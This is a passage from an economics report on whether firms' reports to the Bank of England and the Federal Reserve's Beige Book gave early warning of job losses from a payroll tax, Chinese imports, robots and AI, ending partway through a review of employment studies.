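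That would be the effect of the tax only if nothing else had changed the gap, which is doubtful. The first group was already growing more slowly in the year to November 2024, and most of that year came before the government announced the tax. Those firms may have had weaker demand or more scope to automate, and either could have widened the gap later.

The Bank also sorted firms by an answer they gave after their headcount had changed. A firm might lose a major customer and cut ten posts, then cut one more because of the tax. It could truthfully say that it reduced staff in response to the tax, and all eleven cuts would count towards the 4.5 per cent fall, although the tax caused only one.

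The comparison still helps with attribution because it shows that firms' answers are related to what happened to their staffing. If firms had blamed the tax simply because it was unpopular, their employment would probably not have fallen so much further than everyone else's. But the Bank might find a similar gap if it sorted firms by whether they blamed AI, and many of the same firms might be in both groups. Better question wording can reduce this problem but not remove it.

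### Timing

UK payrolls had fallen for seven months in a row by autumn 2025, and unemployment was 4.7 per cent, according to Reuters' *UK firms' hiring plans are weakest since 2020, BoE survey shows*. The falls therefore began early in 2025. Just before that, when the Panel first asked firms about the tax, more than half expected to reduce staff. This is the clearest advance warning in the UK record, but it came from a specific question about a policy with a known start date, whereas AI has no such date.

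More general questions gave less warning. In the June *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025), the Agents reported that firms were finding it easier to recruit. By the September *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025), when payrolls were already falling, they expected further gradual reductions in employment. The Panel's average forecast for employment growth over the next year did not turn negative until the three months to October, when it reached −0.1 per cent, according to the Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2025).

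UK payrolls had 180,000 fewer people in October 2025 than a year earlier, according to Particle.news' *UK Firms Cut Staff at Fastest Pace Since 2021*. A small change in hiring could produce a fall of that size. Relleen and colleagues reported that just under a million people entered employment in a typical quarter between 2002 and 2007, and a similar number left. At those rates, if 5 per cent fewer people started work and the number leaving stayed the same, employment would fall by nearly 200,000 in a year. Most employers would hardly notice a 5 per cent drop in their own hiring.

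The Agents reported unfilled posts in December 2025, well after payrolls had started to fall, so their reports were not an early warning of that decline, but they may have been an early sign of the weak hiring that followed. Vacancies fell by 27,000 in the first part of 2026, according to RSM UK's *Labour market* (2026). Job postings on the recruitment site Indeed fell by 11 per cent between the start of the year and 17 July, and graduate postings were at their lowest since 2020, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI skills demand hits record high despite broader UK hiring slump* (2026). The Agents reported weaker graduate recruitment in March, but graduate postings could have started falling before then.

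Vacancies can also fall when fewer people change jobs, because employers then have fewer posts to refill. The Agents reported low staff turnover in December and February. Low turnover also slows job cuts made by not replacing leavers. If a firm leaves one in five vacated posts empty, it shrinks by 3 per cent a year when 15 per cent of its staff leave, but by only 2 per cent when 10 per cent leave.

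Changes in hiring over time may eventually help to separate the causes. A single tax rise should lead firms to reduce headcount to a new level and then stop, while the effect of AI should grow as more firms adopt it. By October 2026, many large firms had finished cutting costs and overall hiring plans had improved, but the Agents were hearing more about smaller trainee intakes. This is consistent with tax and weak demand causing most of the general slowdown and AI increasingly holding back entry-level hiring. But firms had also been paying more for junior staff for 18 months, and some may still have been adjusting.

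## Import competition and industrial robots: who noticed first

The UK hiring slowdown is too recent for economists to settle how much of it AI caused. They have had time to estimate the job losses from two older changes in the United States, the growth of imports from China and the spread of industrial robots. Both removed jobs over many years, mostly in particular industries and places, so they resemble job losses from AI more closely than the recessions economists have used to test the Beige Book do.

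The claim that firms noticed first could mean that contacts mentioned the change early, that they conveyed how large it was, or that someone acted on what they said. For Chinese imports, the Beige Book gives qualified support to the first meaning and little to the other two. For robots, it offers almost no evidence either way.

### What contacts said about imports

The Richmond District covers Maryland, Virginia, the Carolinas, Washington, D.C., and most of West Virginia. Its traditional industries, textiles and furniture, faced growing competition from imports. The table shows some of what contacts in these industries and in clothing told the Richmond Fed.

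| Richmond report | What contacts described | Cause they gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | Textile prices held down | Competition from abroad |
| May 2001 | Tumbling furniture sales | Customers' investment losses |
| August 2001 | Lowest textile sales in one manufacturer's memory | Strong dollar, foreign competition |
| November 2001 | Weaker textile sales, more shutdowns expected | Sluggish world economy |
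| October 2002 | Poor textile and clothing sales | Low consumer confidence, strong dollar |
| April 2003 | Slowest furniture sales since 1982 | Mainly a weak economy, partly the Iraq war |
| July 2003 | One clothing firm's shipments down 30 per cent | Partly cheap imports from China |
| November 2003 | Two textile plants closed, with 615 jobs lost | Imports from China |

Contacts cited foreign competition in seven of the 26 Richmond reports counted from June 2000 to November 2003, and named China in two. The count omits three reports from that period (October 2001, January 2003 and March 2003). A count is fairer than selected passages, which can make contacts look prescient, but it still involves some hindsight because Richmond is an obvious District to choose once the outcome is known.

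The mentions came unevenly, with four between January 2001 and January 2002, none in the next nine reports counted, and three in the last four. An analyst tracking their frequency might have concluded in early 2003 that the problem had passed. During the gap, textile and clothing firms complained twice about the strong dollar, which makes imports cheaper. They were partly describing the same pressure, but as something that would ease when the dollar fell.

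Contacts reported job losses more often than they reported foreign competition as the cause. At least nine of the 26 reports mention layoffs or plant closures in textiles or furniture, and only two of those nine also mention foreign competition. A furniture manufacturer told the Federal Reserve in September 2001 that his industry was in "the worst recession since 1981, maybe 1973". The country was in recession, so he may have been right. But managers can easily blame a recession for losses that have a more lasting cause. With AI, many people suspect that firms make the opposite error and blame a fashionable technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

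The complaints about imports also came after jobs had begun to fall. In June 2002, manufacturers told the Federal Reserve that employment had stabilised after two years of general decline, which puts the start of the decline in about spring 2000. The first mention of foreign competition in the count came in January 2001. Nationally, manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to about 14 million at the end of 2003. The monthly payroll figures showed this fall, and the contacts added a possible reason for it. Most of the losses were still to come in January 2001, so that reason could have been useful to a policymaker who took it seriously.

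### Survivors and their neighbours

Some of the most cheerful reports came from firms whose competitors had failed. In April 2002 a North Carolina textile manufacturer told the Federal Reserve that his plants were running around the clock. He credited this partly to an improving economy and partly to the bankruptcies of several competitors, which had increased his market share. In June another producer believed the industry was finally "coming off the bottom of the textile depression". By the end of July, the Federal Reserve (2002) again reported softer demand for textiles. The following year the industry lost 10 per cent of its workforce and more than 50 plants, according to trade association figures in Textile World.

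A contact network can end up interviewing only the firms that survive. Suppose a region has ten mills with 100 workers each. Three close, and each of the other seven hires ten people. The surviving contacts truthfully report headcount growth of 10 per cent, while employment in the industry has fallen from 1,000 to 770.

Contacts outside manufacturing often described the damage better than manufacturers did. In September 2002, retailers in Gastonia, North Carolina, told the Federal Reserve that layoffs at textile plants had weakened their sales. Firms that handle business bankruptcies were busier in areas dependent on manufacturing. A year later, a financial services firm reported negative "ripple effects" from the textile industry. In July 2003, contacts in north-western North Carolina said laid-off factory workers were staying unemployed for a long time. Economists later found the same local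 damage, much of which an interviewer would have missed by speaking only to manufacturers.

### What the reports left out about size

The 26 reports give only one count of jobs lost to imports, the 615 lost at one textile firm. That is about 0.02 per cent of the national fall in manufacturing employment, and nobody could have estimated the total from it. Other contacts said that foreign firms were gaining market share but did not say how much.

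The surrounding text also made the losses easy to overlook. The November 2003 report opened with faster growth in the District and described manufacturers' reports as "otherwise upbeat". A sentiment index would probably have improved. In the next edition, the Federal Reserve reported continued signs of a rebound in Richmond's manufacturing. Orders can recover from a recession while an industry keeps losing plants to foreign competitors.

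The national summary left out still more detail. In July 2003, the Federal Reserve (2003) summary listed falling textile shipments in Richmond and Atlanta among several weak spots but gave no cause. In October, the Federal Reserve (2003) summary noted "marked deterioration" in textiles in several Districts, again without giving a cause. Yet textile and clothing manufacturers had told the Richmond Fed for the same edition that foreign firms were taking their market share.

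The Dallas Fed heard about China three months before the first mention of China in the Richmond count. In April 2003, metals producers told the Dallas Fed that "stiff competition from China" was partly responsible for weak demand (Federal Reserve 2003). Someone who read both Districts' reports could have seen that the problem extended beyond textiles and furniture, but would have had no estimate of its size.

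### The estimates that came later

Economists took about a decade to produce a widely cited estimate. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports roughly as follows:

$$\text{Exposure}_i = \sum_j \frac{L_{ij}}{L_j} \times \frac{\Delta M_j}{L_i}$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is the number of workers in area $i$ and industry $j$ at the start of the period, $L_j$ is the industry's national workforce, $L_i$ is the area's total workforce, and $\Delta M_j$ is the rise in imports from China. Suppose an area with 10,000 workers employs 1 per cent of the country's furniture workers, and furniture imports rise by $1 billion. The area's share of the rise is $10 million, or $1,000 per worker. The calculation then adds the per-worker figures for the area's other industries.

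Imports can also rise because American customers are buying more, which could help local firms and hide the harm from import competition. Autor and colleagues therefore used the growth of Chinese imports in other high-income countries to isolate the part of the rise caused by China's growing capacity to export. They found that more exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. In their main specification, import competition accounted for one-quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period.

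A later paper by Acemoglu and co-authors, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), estimated the losses at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. This estimate is larger partly because it includes jobs outside manufacturing, such as those at suppliers.

Autor and colleagues first circulated their results as a working paper in 2012, about nine years after Richmond's contacts named China, though firm reports nearly always come before causal estimates. They attributed a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment to Chinese import competition, so contacts who blamed weak demand may have been right about their own firms. A policymaker who blamed China for every closed plant would have greatly overestimated the effect.

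### Whether anyone acted

The Beige Book does not record how its readers used it. Its main audience, the Fed's interest-rate committee, cannot direct help to one town or industry. A closed mill in North Carolina matters to that committee mainly through its effect on the national economy, which was improving in late 2003.

Policymakers also heard about imports from other sources. The Congressional Research Service (2004), which advises Congress, reported in January that textiles and clothing faced strong import competition and had lost many jobs. It also noted that nearly all major industrial countries, including China, had lost manufacturing jobs since 1995, which suggests that trade was not the only cause. The American Textile Manufacturers Institute, a trade association, blamed Chinese imports and accused the Bush administration of failing to address the industry's problems. Its members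 stood to gain from limits on imports, so officials had some reason to discount its claims.

People within the affected industries also disagreed, which could have given policymakers a reason to wait. In July 2003, the month Richmond's contacts first named China in the count, Woodworking Network (2003) quoted an official of a furniture manufacturers' association who thought people could overstate the role of imports in plant closures. He expected imports to level off and thought they might already have done so.

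### Industrial robots

The best-known estimate for robots comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They also compared local areas, using each area's mix of industries to measure its exposure to robots. Their work suggests that automation may have eliminated 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*

None of the 26 Richmond reports mentions robots. This is weak evidence that contacts missed them, because carmakers, the biggest users, were concentrated in other Districts. A proper test would require counting mentions of robots in the Chicago and Cleveland reports from the 1990s onwards. Until someone does that, the robot episode cannot support a claim that firms gave early warning or that they failed to.

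Contacts may also have had little reason to present automation as a loss. At a furniture trade show in April 2003, the head of the manufacturer Vaughan-Bassett said the company had "increased production by 25 percent without adding one extra person". He was proud of this and said it helped the country. Vaughan-Bassett could truthfully have reported no job cuts, as could a firm that uses AI to grow without hiring.

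The national robot estimate depends on assumptions about how cheaper goods and new work benefit everyone else, because comparing areas shows only how much worse the exposed ones did. The effects of carmakers' use of robots are also hard to separate from those of their other troubles. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs lost. Young people entering the labour force were hurt most, while existing factory workers often kept their jobs and took on new tasks. Germany's system of training and job protection may explain some of the difference. If AI has a similar effect, employers could report stable staffing for years while school leavers and graduates found fewer openings.

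### Worries that came to little

Searching old reports for mentions of imports from China finds only a worry that came true. In the mid-2000s, many people also feared that companies would move millions of American office jobs abroad. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in 2007 that 22 to 29 per cent of US jobs were, or would become, potentially offshorable within a decade or two, but he did not predict how many would move. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), Adam Ozimek, an economist at the freelancing company Upwork, found that the occupations Blinder had rated highly offshorable had lost few jobs in total, and that more of them had grown than shrunk. Like today's measures of AI exposure, Blinder's measure was based on what could happen to an occupation's tasks.

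In May 2001, contacts in Charlotte told the Federal Reserve that they feared job losses from the merger of two banks, First Union and Wachovia. A month later, the Federal Reserve reported that uncertainty about bank mergers was holding back home sales in Greensboro. The subject does not come up again in the Richmond reports counted. The merger may still have led to job losses, but a reader in 2001 had no obvious way to tell that textile imports would matter far more.

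The China episode illustrates what contacts can notice, but not how often their warnings are right. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the structural worries they raised led to large job losses. If, for example, contacts raised 20 such worries in a decade and two led to large losses, a historian who looked up only those two would find a perfect record, while a policymaker who had acted on all 20 would have been right one time in ten. A researcher could do the count by choosing search terms in advance, for worries that faded as well as those that came true, and applying them to every District. For the period of the Richmond count, that would mean searching 348 District reports instead of 26.

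## What US firms have told the Federal Reserve about AI and jobs

Most of the American firms' reports about AI describe jobs that employers left unfilled or never created, and few describe layoffs. The reports are recent, so it is too early to tell whether they will prove as important as the textile makers' complaints about China or fade like the worries about bank mergers.

### April 2023 to August 2026

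Sutherland's *A Beige Book Turning Point* collects Beige Book passages about AI. In June 2022, contacts mentioned AI as one of several IT services in strong demand. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, some contacts had begun to use AI "in lieu of hiring for certain professional positions". Contacts were also automating repetitive jobs for which they were short of staff.

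Those shortages make the April 2023 report harder to interpret. A firm that could not find a suitable analyst would have gone without one anyway, so its use of AI did not displace anyone. The passage does not show how many of the firms using AI were in that position.

By October 2025 the labour market was weaker. According to the passage that Saphir quoted, employers in most Districts were reducing headcount through layoffs and attrition, for reasons that included weak demand, uncertainty and, "in some cases", more investment in AI. "Most" refers to Districts where employers were cutting staff for any reason, so the passage does not show that AI was reducing jobs in most Districts. It also does not specify whether the cuts linked to AI were layoffs or attrition. Some may not have been displacement, because a firm can cut staff to pay for AI before the software does any of their work.

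In the next edition, published in November 2025, the Federal Reserve reported that AI had replaced entry-level posts at a few firms or made existing workers productive enough to limit new hiring. Employment had fallen slightly overall. More Districts described firms holding down headcount through hiring freezes, attrition and replacement-only hiring than through layoffs. Those methods were common among firms in general, so a hiring freeze alone is not evidence that AI is reducing a firm's hiring.

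In January 2026, AI still had a limited effect on hiring, though some firms were changing their workforce plans in anticipation, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Federal Reserve report finds a mild upswing in the economy*. The Federal Reserve reported that by April most Districts still saw no significant effect on overall staffing, but some said higher productivity from AI had allowed "many firms" to delay or reduce hiring.

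The evidence of job losses from AI then became weaker. The Federal Reserve did not mention AI in its June national summary, but it partly attributed mixed demand for professional services jobs to "technological and operational changes", a passage that a keyword search for AI would miss. In July it reported that firms in a few Districts were using more AI, either to screen job applicants or to raise productivity, but it did not link this to lower headcount. The Federal Reserve's *The Beige Book* (2026) for August recorded both positive and negative effects of AI on labour demand but did not indicate which was larger.

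The table shows what AI had changed in each edition and whom the Federal Reserve gave as the source.

| Edition | Source of the report | Effect on staffing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Some contacts | AI used instead of some professional hires |
| October 2025 | Contacts, "in some cases" | Layoffs or attrition, not separated |
| November 2025 | A few firms | Entry-level posts replaced, new hiring limited |
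| January 2026 | Some firms | Plans changed in anticipation |
| April 2026 | Some Districts, about "many firms" | Hiring delayed or reduced |
| June 2026 | None | AI not named |
| July 2026 | A few Districts | No staffing cuts linked to AI |
| August 2026 | Districts, number not given | Positive and negative effects on demand |
| October 2026 | Some firms in five Districts | Attrition, delayed hiring, fewer new jobs expected |

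This table is not a reliable time series. Some entries describe what firms reported and others what Districts reported, and "a few firms" in November 2025 could be more or fewer than the "many firms" of April 2026. Dallas wrote the national summary for November 2025, New York for April 2026, Kansas City for June, Chicago for July, Minneapolis for August and Philadelphia for October. Each bank decided whether to mention AI and how to describe its prevalence. AI's effect on hiring may have faded between April and July, or economists in Chicago may have considered AI less important to mention than their colleagues in New York did.

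An analyst could partly avoid this problem by using the District reports instead. The eight editions each year contain 96 of them, few enough for two people to read separately and code by the same rules. District staff also choose what to include, but the count would not depend on which bank wrote the summary.

### What the Districts reported in October 2026

The October 2026 summary was the first in this sequence to count the Districts where firms reported effects of AI on jobs. In five of the 12, some firms that had raised productivity with AI had delayed hiring, reduced staff through attrition or expected to create fewer jobs. Firms had been giving similar accounts for at least a year, although Ehsan treated this summary as the point when AI entered the Fed's reporting on jobs across a meaningful share of the country.

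The summary did not identify the five Districts. Four District reports contain matching accounts:

- In New York, some large organisations were cutting particular roles or pausing hiring as they built AI into their operations, and demand for marketing staff had weakened, Liu reported.
- In Chicago, a business services firm said that productivity gains from AI allowed it to reduce its workforce through attrition.
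- In Dallas, an accounting contact said some large firms were delaying employment contracts because AI could reduce their need for entry-level staff, according to Brown (2026), in *Fed's Beige Book tells inflation story*.
- In Minneapolis, IT staffing contacts told the Federal Reserve that AI was slowing the creation of new jobs but was not causing layoffs.

Only the Chicago account clearly comes from a firm describing its own staffing. The Dallas contact described decisions at other firms. The Minneapolis contacts supply staff to other employers, so they can see when several clients order fewer people, but they must learn the reason from those clients. Staffing agencies can notice a change before any single employer thinks it worth mentioning. However, a Reserve Bank may count the same change twice if it interviews both an agency and its clients.

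The accounts also describe different stages of a staffing decision. Attrition at the Chicago firm has already reduced its payroll, while the delay reported in Dallas may not lead to a lasting reduction. If an accounting firm moves a graduate's start date from September to January, it has one fewer person on its payroll for four months, but the job is lost only if the firm then withdraws the offer. Someone would have to ask the firm again to find out whether it did.

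The national summary combined firms that had already let staff numbers fall through attrition with firms that only expected to create fewer jobs. The second group had not yet done anything that would show up in October's payroll figures. The headline "AI is starting to cost jobs" therefore fits the attrition better than the expectations.

The Dallas report also describes a staffing firm whose AI agents conducted more than 180 hours of job interviews in two days, while people reviewed the results and made the hiring decisions. That many interviews would take about 11 recruiters working eight hours a day. The firm did not necessarily need 11 fewer people, because without the software it might have interviewed far fewer candidates.

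### Why five Districts is not a measure of size

A District counts towards the five if even one contact there described an effect. The number of Districts therefore depends on how many firms each Reserve Bank asks, as well as how many firms AI affects.

Suppose a share $p$ of firms has reduced hiring because of AI, and each Reserve Bank discusses the subject with $n$ firms chosen at random. If one positive answer is enough for a District to count, the expected number of Districts is:

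$$D = 12 \times \left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that no firm in a District reports an effect. The table gives the result for two hypothetical sample sizes.

| Share of firms affected | Districts, 50 firms asked in each | Districts, 100 firms asked in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| 2% | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| 10% | 11.9 | 12.0 |

If AI had reduced hiring at only 1 per cent of firms, about five Districts would report an effect with 50 firms surveyed in each. If the banks asked twice as many firms, the count would rise to about eight with no change in the economy. With 50 firms per District, doubling the share of firms affected from 5 to 10 per cent would add less than one District. The count would therefore give policymakers little information about whether the problem was growing at the point when they most needed it.

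The calculation cannot estimate how many firms were affected in October, because Beige Book contacts are not chosen at random and a bank may want several similar accounts before it mentions a subject. But it does show that "five Districts" is compatible with a very small share of firms being affected. Job losses could still be large if those firms include major employers.

A survey that puts the same question to every respondent can provide the missing share. The Minneapolis Fed already does this for prices. It reported in October that more than a third of firms in a monthly survey had raised prices in September, about the same share as in the previous report. On AI, the same report refers only to "IT staffing contacts". Adding one question about unfilled posts to the monthly survey would give the bank a figure to follow over time, like the Australian statistics bureau's.

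### Jobs that AI spending creates

Some firms were hiring less because of AI, but others were hiring because customers were spending heavily on it. In the October edition, a panel manufacturer in the Richmond District was expanding into a second site to supply data centres. Business services firms in the Kansas City District said spending on technology and infrastructure was bringing work to consultants, IT firms and engineers. Developers were still struggling to find qualified electricians and technicians.

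These jobs help explain how total employment can hold up, but they are a poor substitute for the jobs other firms are not creating. A graduate whose accounting contract is on hold cannot start work as an electrician the following month. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished, and new projects can stop suddenly. Texas paused permits for data centres while it reviewed their effects on the electricity grid and water supplies, which slowed new activity.

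Some data centre work also displaces other construction. Contacts in Chicago said that very large projects were using up construction capacity. An electrical equipment distributor there told the Chicago Fed that technology companies had tried to buy all its available stock, though suppliers resisted because they had promised equipment to other customers. If a clinic or warehouse has to wait for a transformer, the jobs on that site are delayed too.

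Changes unrelated to AI can hide its effect in the same way. Firms in Minnesota said paid-leave legislation required them to hire more people to cover for absent staff. Employment across the Minneapolis District rose slightly, even though IT recruiters saw fewer new jobs. Janitors in the District felt less secure in their jobs, partly because of cleaning robots and partly because so many offices were empty.

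In August, contacts in the Boston District said that opportunities for recent graduates had improved from a year earlier, although jobs were still scarce relative to the number of applicants. This is some evidence against the view that AI will make entry-level hiring steadily worse, but it covers only one District and all graduates together, so hiring could still have fallen in accounting or IT.

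By November 2026, employment was rising slightly nationwide, with eight Districts adding jobs and four steady, according to *November 2026* (2026) by economyxAI, a website that scores each edition of the Beige Book. The site raised its labour market score from 0.25 to 0.50 on a scale from −2 to +2. But most hiring was still to replace people who had left, and many firms were hesitant. The November reading is therefore consistent with what contacts had said about AI a month earlier.

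### Whether to believe the explanation

Executives have a financial reason to attribute a smaller workforce to AI. In an article for investors, Ehsan points out that a company keeps more of each dollar of sales if its output grows and its headcount does not, and recommends a fund that gives more weight to ordinary companies using AI to cut costs. An executive who knows that investors think this way may prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to AI rather than admit that orders are weak.

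Firms have less incentive to overstate AI's role in job cuts to the Beige Book than on an earnings call, because the Beige Book does not name its contacts and so their remarks cannot raise their share price. Still, an executive who has told shareholders and employees that AI made the jobs unnecessary will probably tell the Reserve Bank the same thing, and may well believe it. Managers who have just spent a lot of money on AI have a further reason to think it is working.

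Managers may cite AI because it is a fashionable explanation, and this is harder to rule out than a deliberate attempt to make their firms look good. Business leaders follow the same news, so if much of it is about AI replacing junior staff, managers in several Districts may independently give the same explanation. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

However, some of the October accounts are more restrained than they would probably be if contacts were repeating the most dramatic version of a fashionable story. The IT recruiters in Minneapolis, for example, volunteered that AI was not causing layoffs. The Dallas account is about one kind of contract at one kind of firm, so an interviewer could check it by asking accounting firms how many offers they had postponed.

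The timing is also evidence against the idea that firms only use AI as an excuse for job cuts caused by weak demand. Employment had fallen slightly according to the November 2025 edition, but by October 2026 it was growing slightly or modestly in eight Districts. Fewer firms should have needed an excuse by then, yet firms in five Districts still linked lower staffing or hiring plans to AI. This evidence is modest because the wording of the two editions is not comparable and demand was still weak in some industries. Higher fuel and other costs were also reducing profits, which gave firms another reason to save on staff.

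Even a candid contact may not know why a firm is hiring fewer people. A recruiter can see that a client has asked for five programmers this year instead of ten. The client may have asked for fewer because AI helped its existing programmers work faster, because a project ended, or because it expected AI to improve and did not want to hire people it might soon have to dismiss. In the last case, AI would have reduced hiring before doing any of the work, and the client might reverse its decision if the software fell short of expectations.

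### How the reports reach policymakers

The Federal Reserve uses the Beige Book to supplement statistics and to identify trends that don't yet show up in them. The book does not represent the views of Fed officials, so a sentence about AI in its national summary does not mean that the interest-rate committee considers AI a threat to jobs.

In October 2026 inflation was a more urgent concern for the committee. Prices had risen 3.7 per cent in a year, and in September the Fed had raised the upper end of its target range for interest rates to 4 per cent. Brown said it was considering another increase. Reports that a few firms were hiring less would have been a weak argument against raising rates. Cheaper borrowing could encourage firms to expand, but it would not restore the need for invoice clerks at a firm that had automated invoicing, and it could add to inflation.

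The committee also receives job statistics, but these can miss a fall in hiring. Ehsan took the low number of new claims for unemployment benefits, 197,000 in the week to 3 October, as a sign that the hard data were still strong. New claims are a timely measure of layoffs, but the firms in the five Districts mostly described attrition and delayed hiring. A clerk who retires does not normally claim unemployment benefits, and neither does a student who cannot find a first job. Claims could stay low for years while employers created fewer entry-level posts. Unemployment rose from 4.1 to 4.2 per cent in September but fell back to 4.1 per cent in October, so it gave no clear signal either.

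## What employment data show about AI, and why firm reports can differ

Firms in five Federal Reserve Districts linked lower staffing or hiring plans to AI in October 2026, but their accounts do not show how many jobs were lost as a result. Economists have looked for AI's effect on jobs in payroll records, household surveys and job advertisements. None of the main studies finds a clear fall in total employment because of AI. Several find weaker hiring of young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, or at small firms that use it. Researchers disagree about how much of this weakness AI caused.

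### Two kinds of comparison

Many studies compare occupations with high and low AI exposure before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A widely used exposure score comes from Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, who rated the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half if the model would need additional software to do so. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, and a model could speed up eight of them this much alone and six more with additional software. The occupation's score is (8 + 3) / 20, or 0.55.

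An exposure score describes what AI could do, not whether employers use it for those tasks or need fewer people when they do. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, warn that people often treat exposure as a measure of displacement risk. A tax adviser and a complaints handler might have the same score, but if AI makes their work cheaper, the tax adviser could gain new clients, while the number of complaints will not rise.

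Other studies compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that do not. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{Estimated effect} = \Delta E_{\text{adopters}} - \Delta E_{\text{non-adopters}}$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the percentage change in employment after the adopters start using AI. If adopters grow by 4 per cent and other firms by 7 per cent, the estimated effect is −3 percentage points. This is the effect of AI only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is hard to guarantee because firms choose whether to adopt. For example, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Adopts AI?* that a firm's size and digital infrastructure help to predict whether it adopts AI in Denmark.

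### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates their 2025 study with payroll records up to June 2026. The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

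Researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

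The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, not because young workers left or lost their jobs more often than before. This matches what contacts have told central banks about unfilled posts. Employment of young workers also fell most in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to complete tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

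Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. They tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
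|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. AI is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so if it is replacing that knowledge, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The smaller figure is more accurate if graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3.

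Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points, and not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey run by the government. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most in education, health and public administration, where the national survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed occupations.

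Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because young people who could not find work at ADP's clients found it elsewhere. They also note that the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole country would probably exaggerate the problem.

### The national mix of occupations

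The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects in the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share in the most exposed occupations should shrink. A common way to measure such change is:

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |s_{it} - s_{i0}|$$

Here $s_{i0}$ is occupation $i$'s share of employment at the start and $s_{it}$ is its share at time $t$. If clerks fall from 10 to 9.7 per cent of workers and nurses' share rises by the same amount, $D$ is 0.3 percentage points.

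In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab reported that the US labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but they found that this had begun before AI was in wide use (quoted in Datamation, *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, 2025).

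Later results are similar. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, and none in a follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an update on 14 October 2026 again found no clear signal.

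The Budget Lab uses the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate. The survey represents the whole country, which the ADP sample does not, but it is too small to track young workers in particular occupations very precisely. The occupational mix also does not show changes within an occupation. If employers replaced 1,000 junior programmers with 1,000 experienced ones, $D$ would be zero.

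### Danish firms that use AI

Denmark has unusually good data for comparing firms that have adopted AI with other firms, because researchers can link surveys about AI to monthly records of everyone's pay. Two research teams have done this and reached different conclusions.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. Those who used chatbots had the same changes in earnings and hours as those who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

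That last result most directly challenges the view that AI explains the American gap. But even in the comparison workplaces, where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots for work. Support from employers nearly doubled that share. If staffing needs fall in proportion to the share of workers who use chatbots, comparing a workplace with 80 per cent users to one with 40 per cent captures only half of the effect at the first workplace. The records also end in December 2024, before most firms could use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

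Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, had data up to late 2025. Their working paper, which Denmark's central bank published in September 2026, compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industries that reported no use. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They estimated the path each firm's employment was on in 2021 and 2022.
2. They extended that path and measured how far the firm's actual employment departed from it each month.
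3. They compared the average departure among adopters with that among non-adopters.

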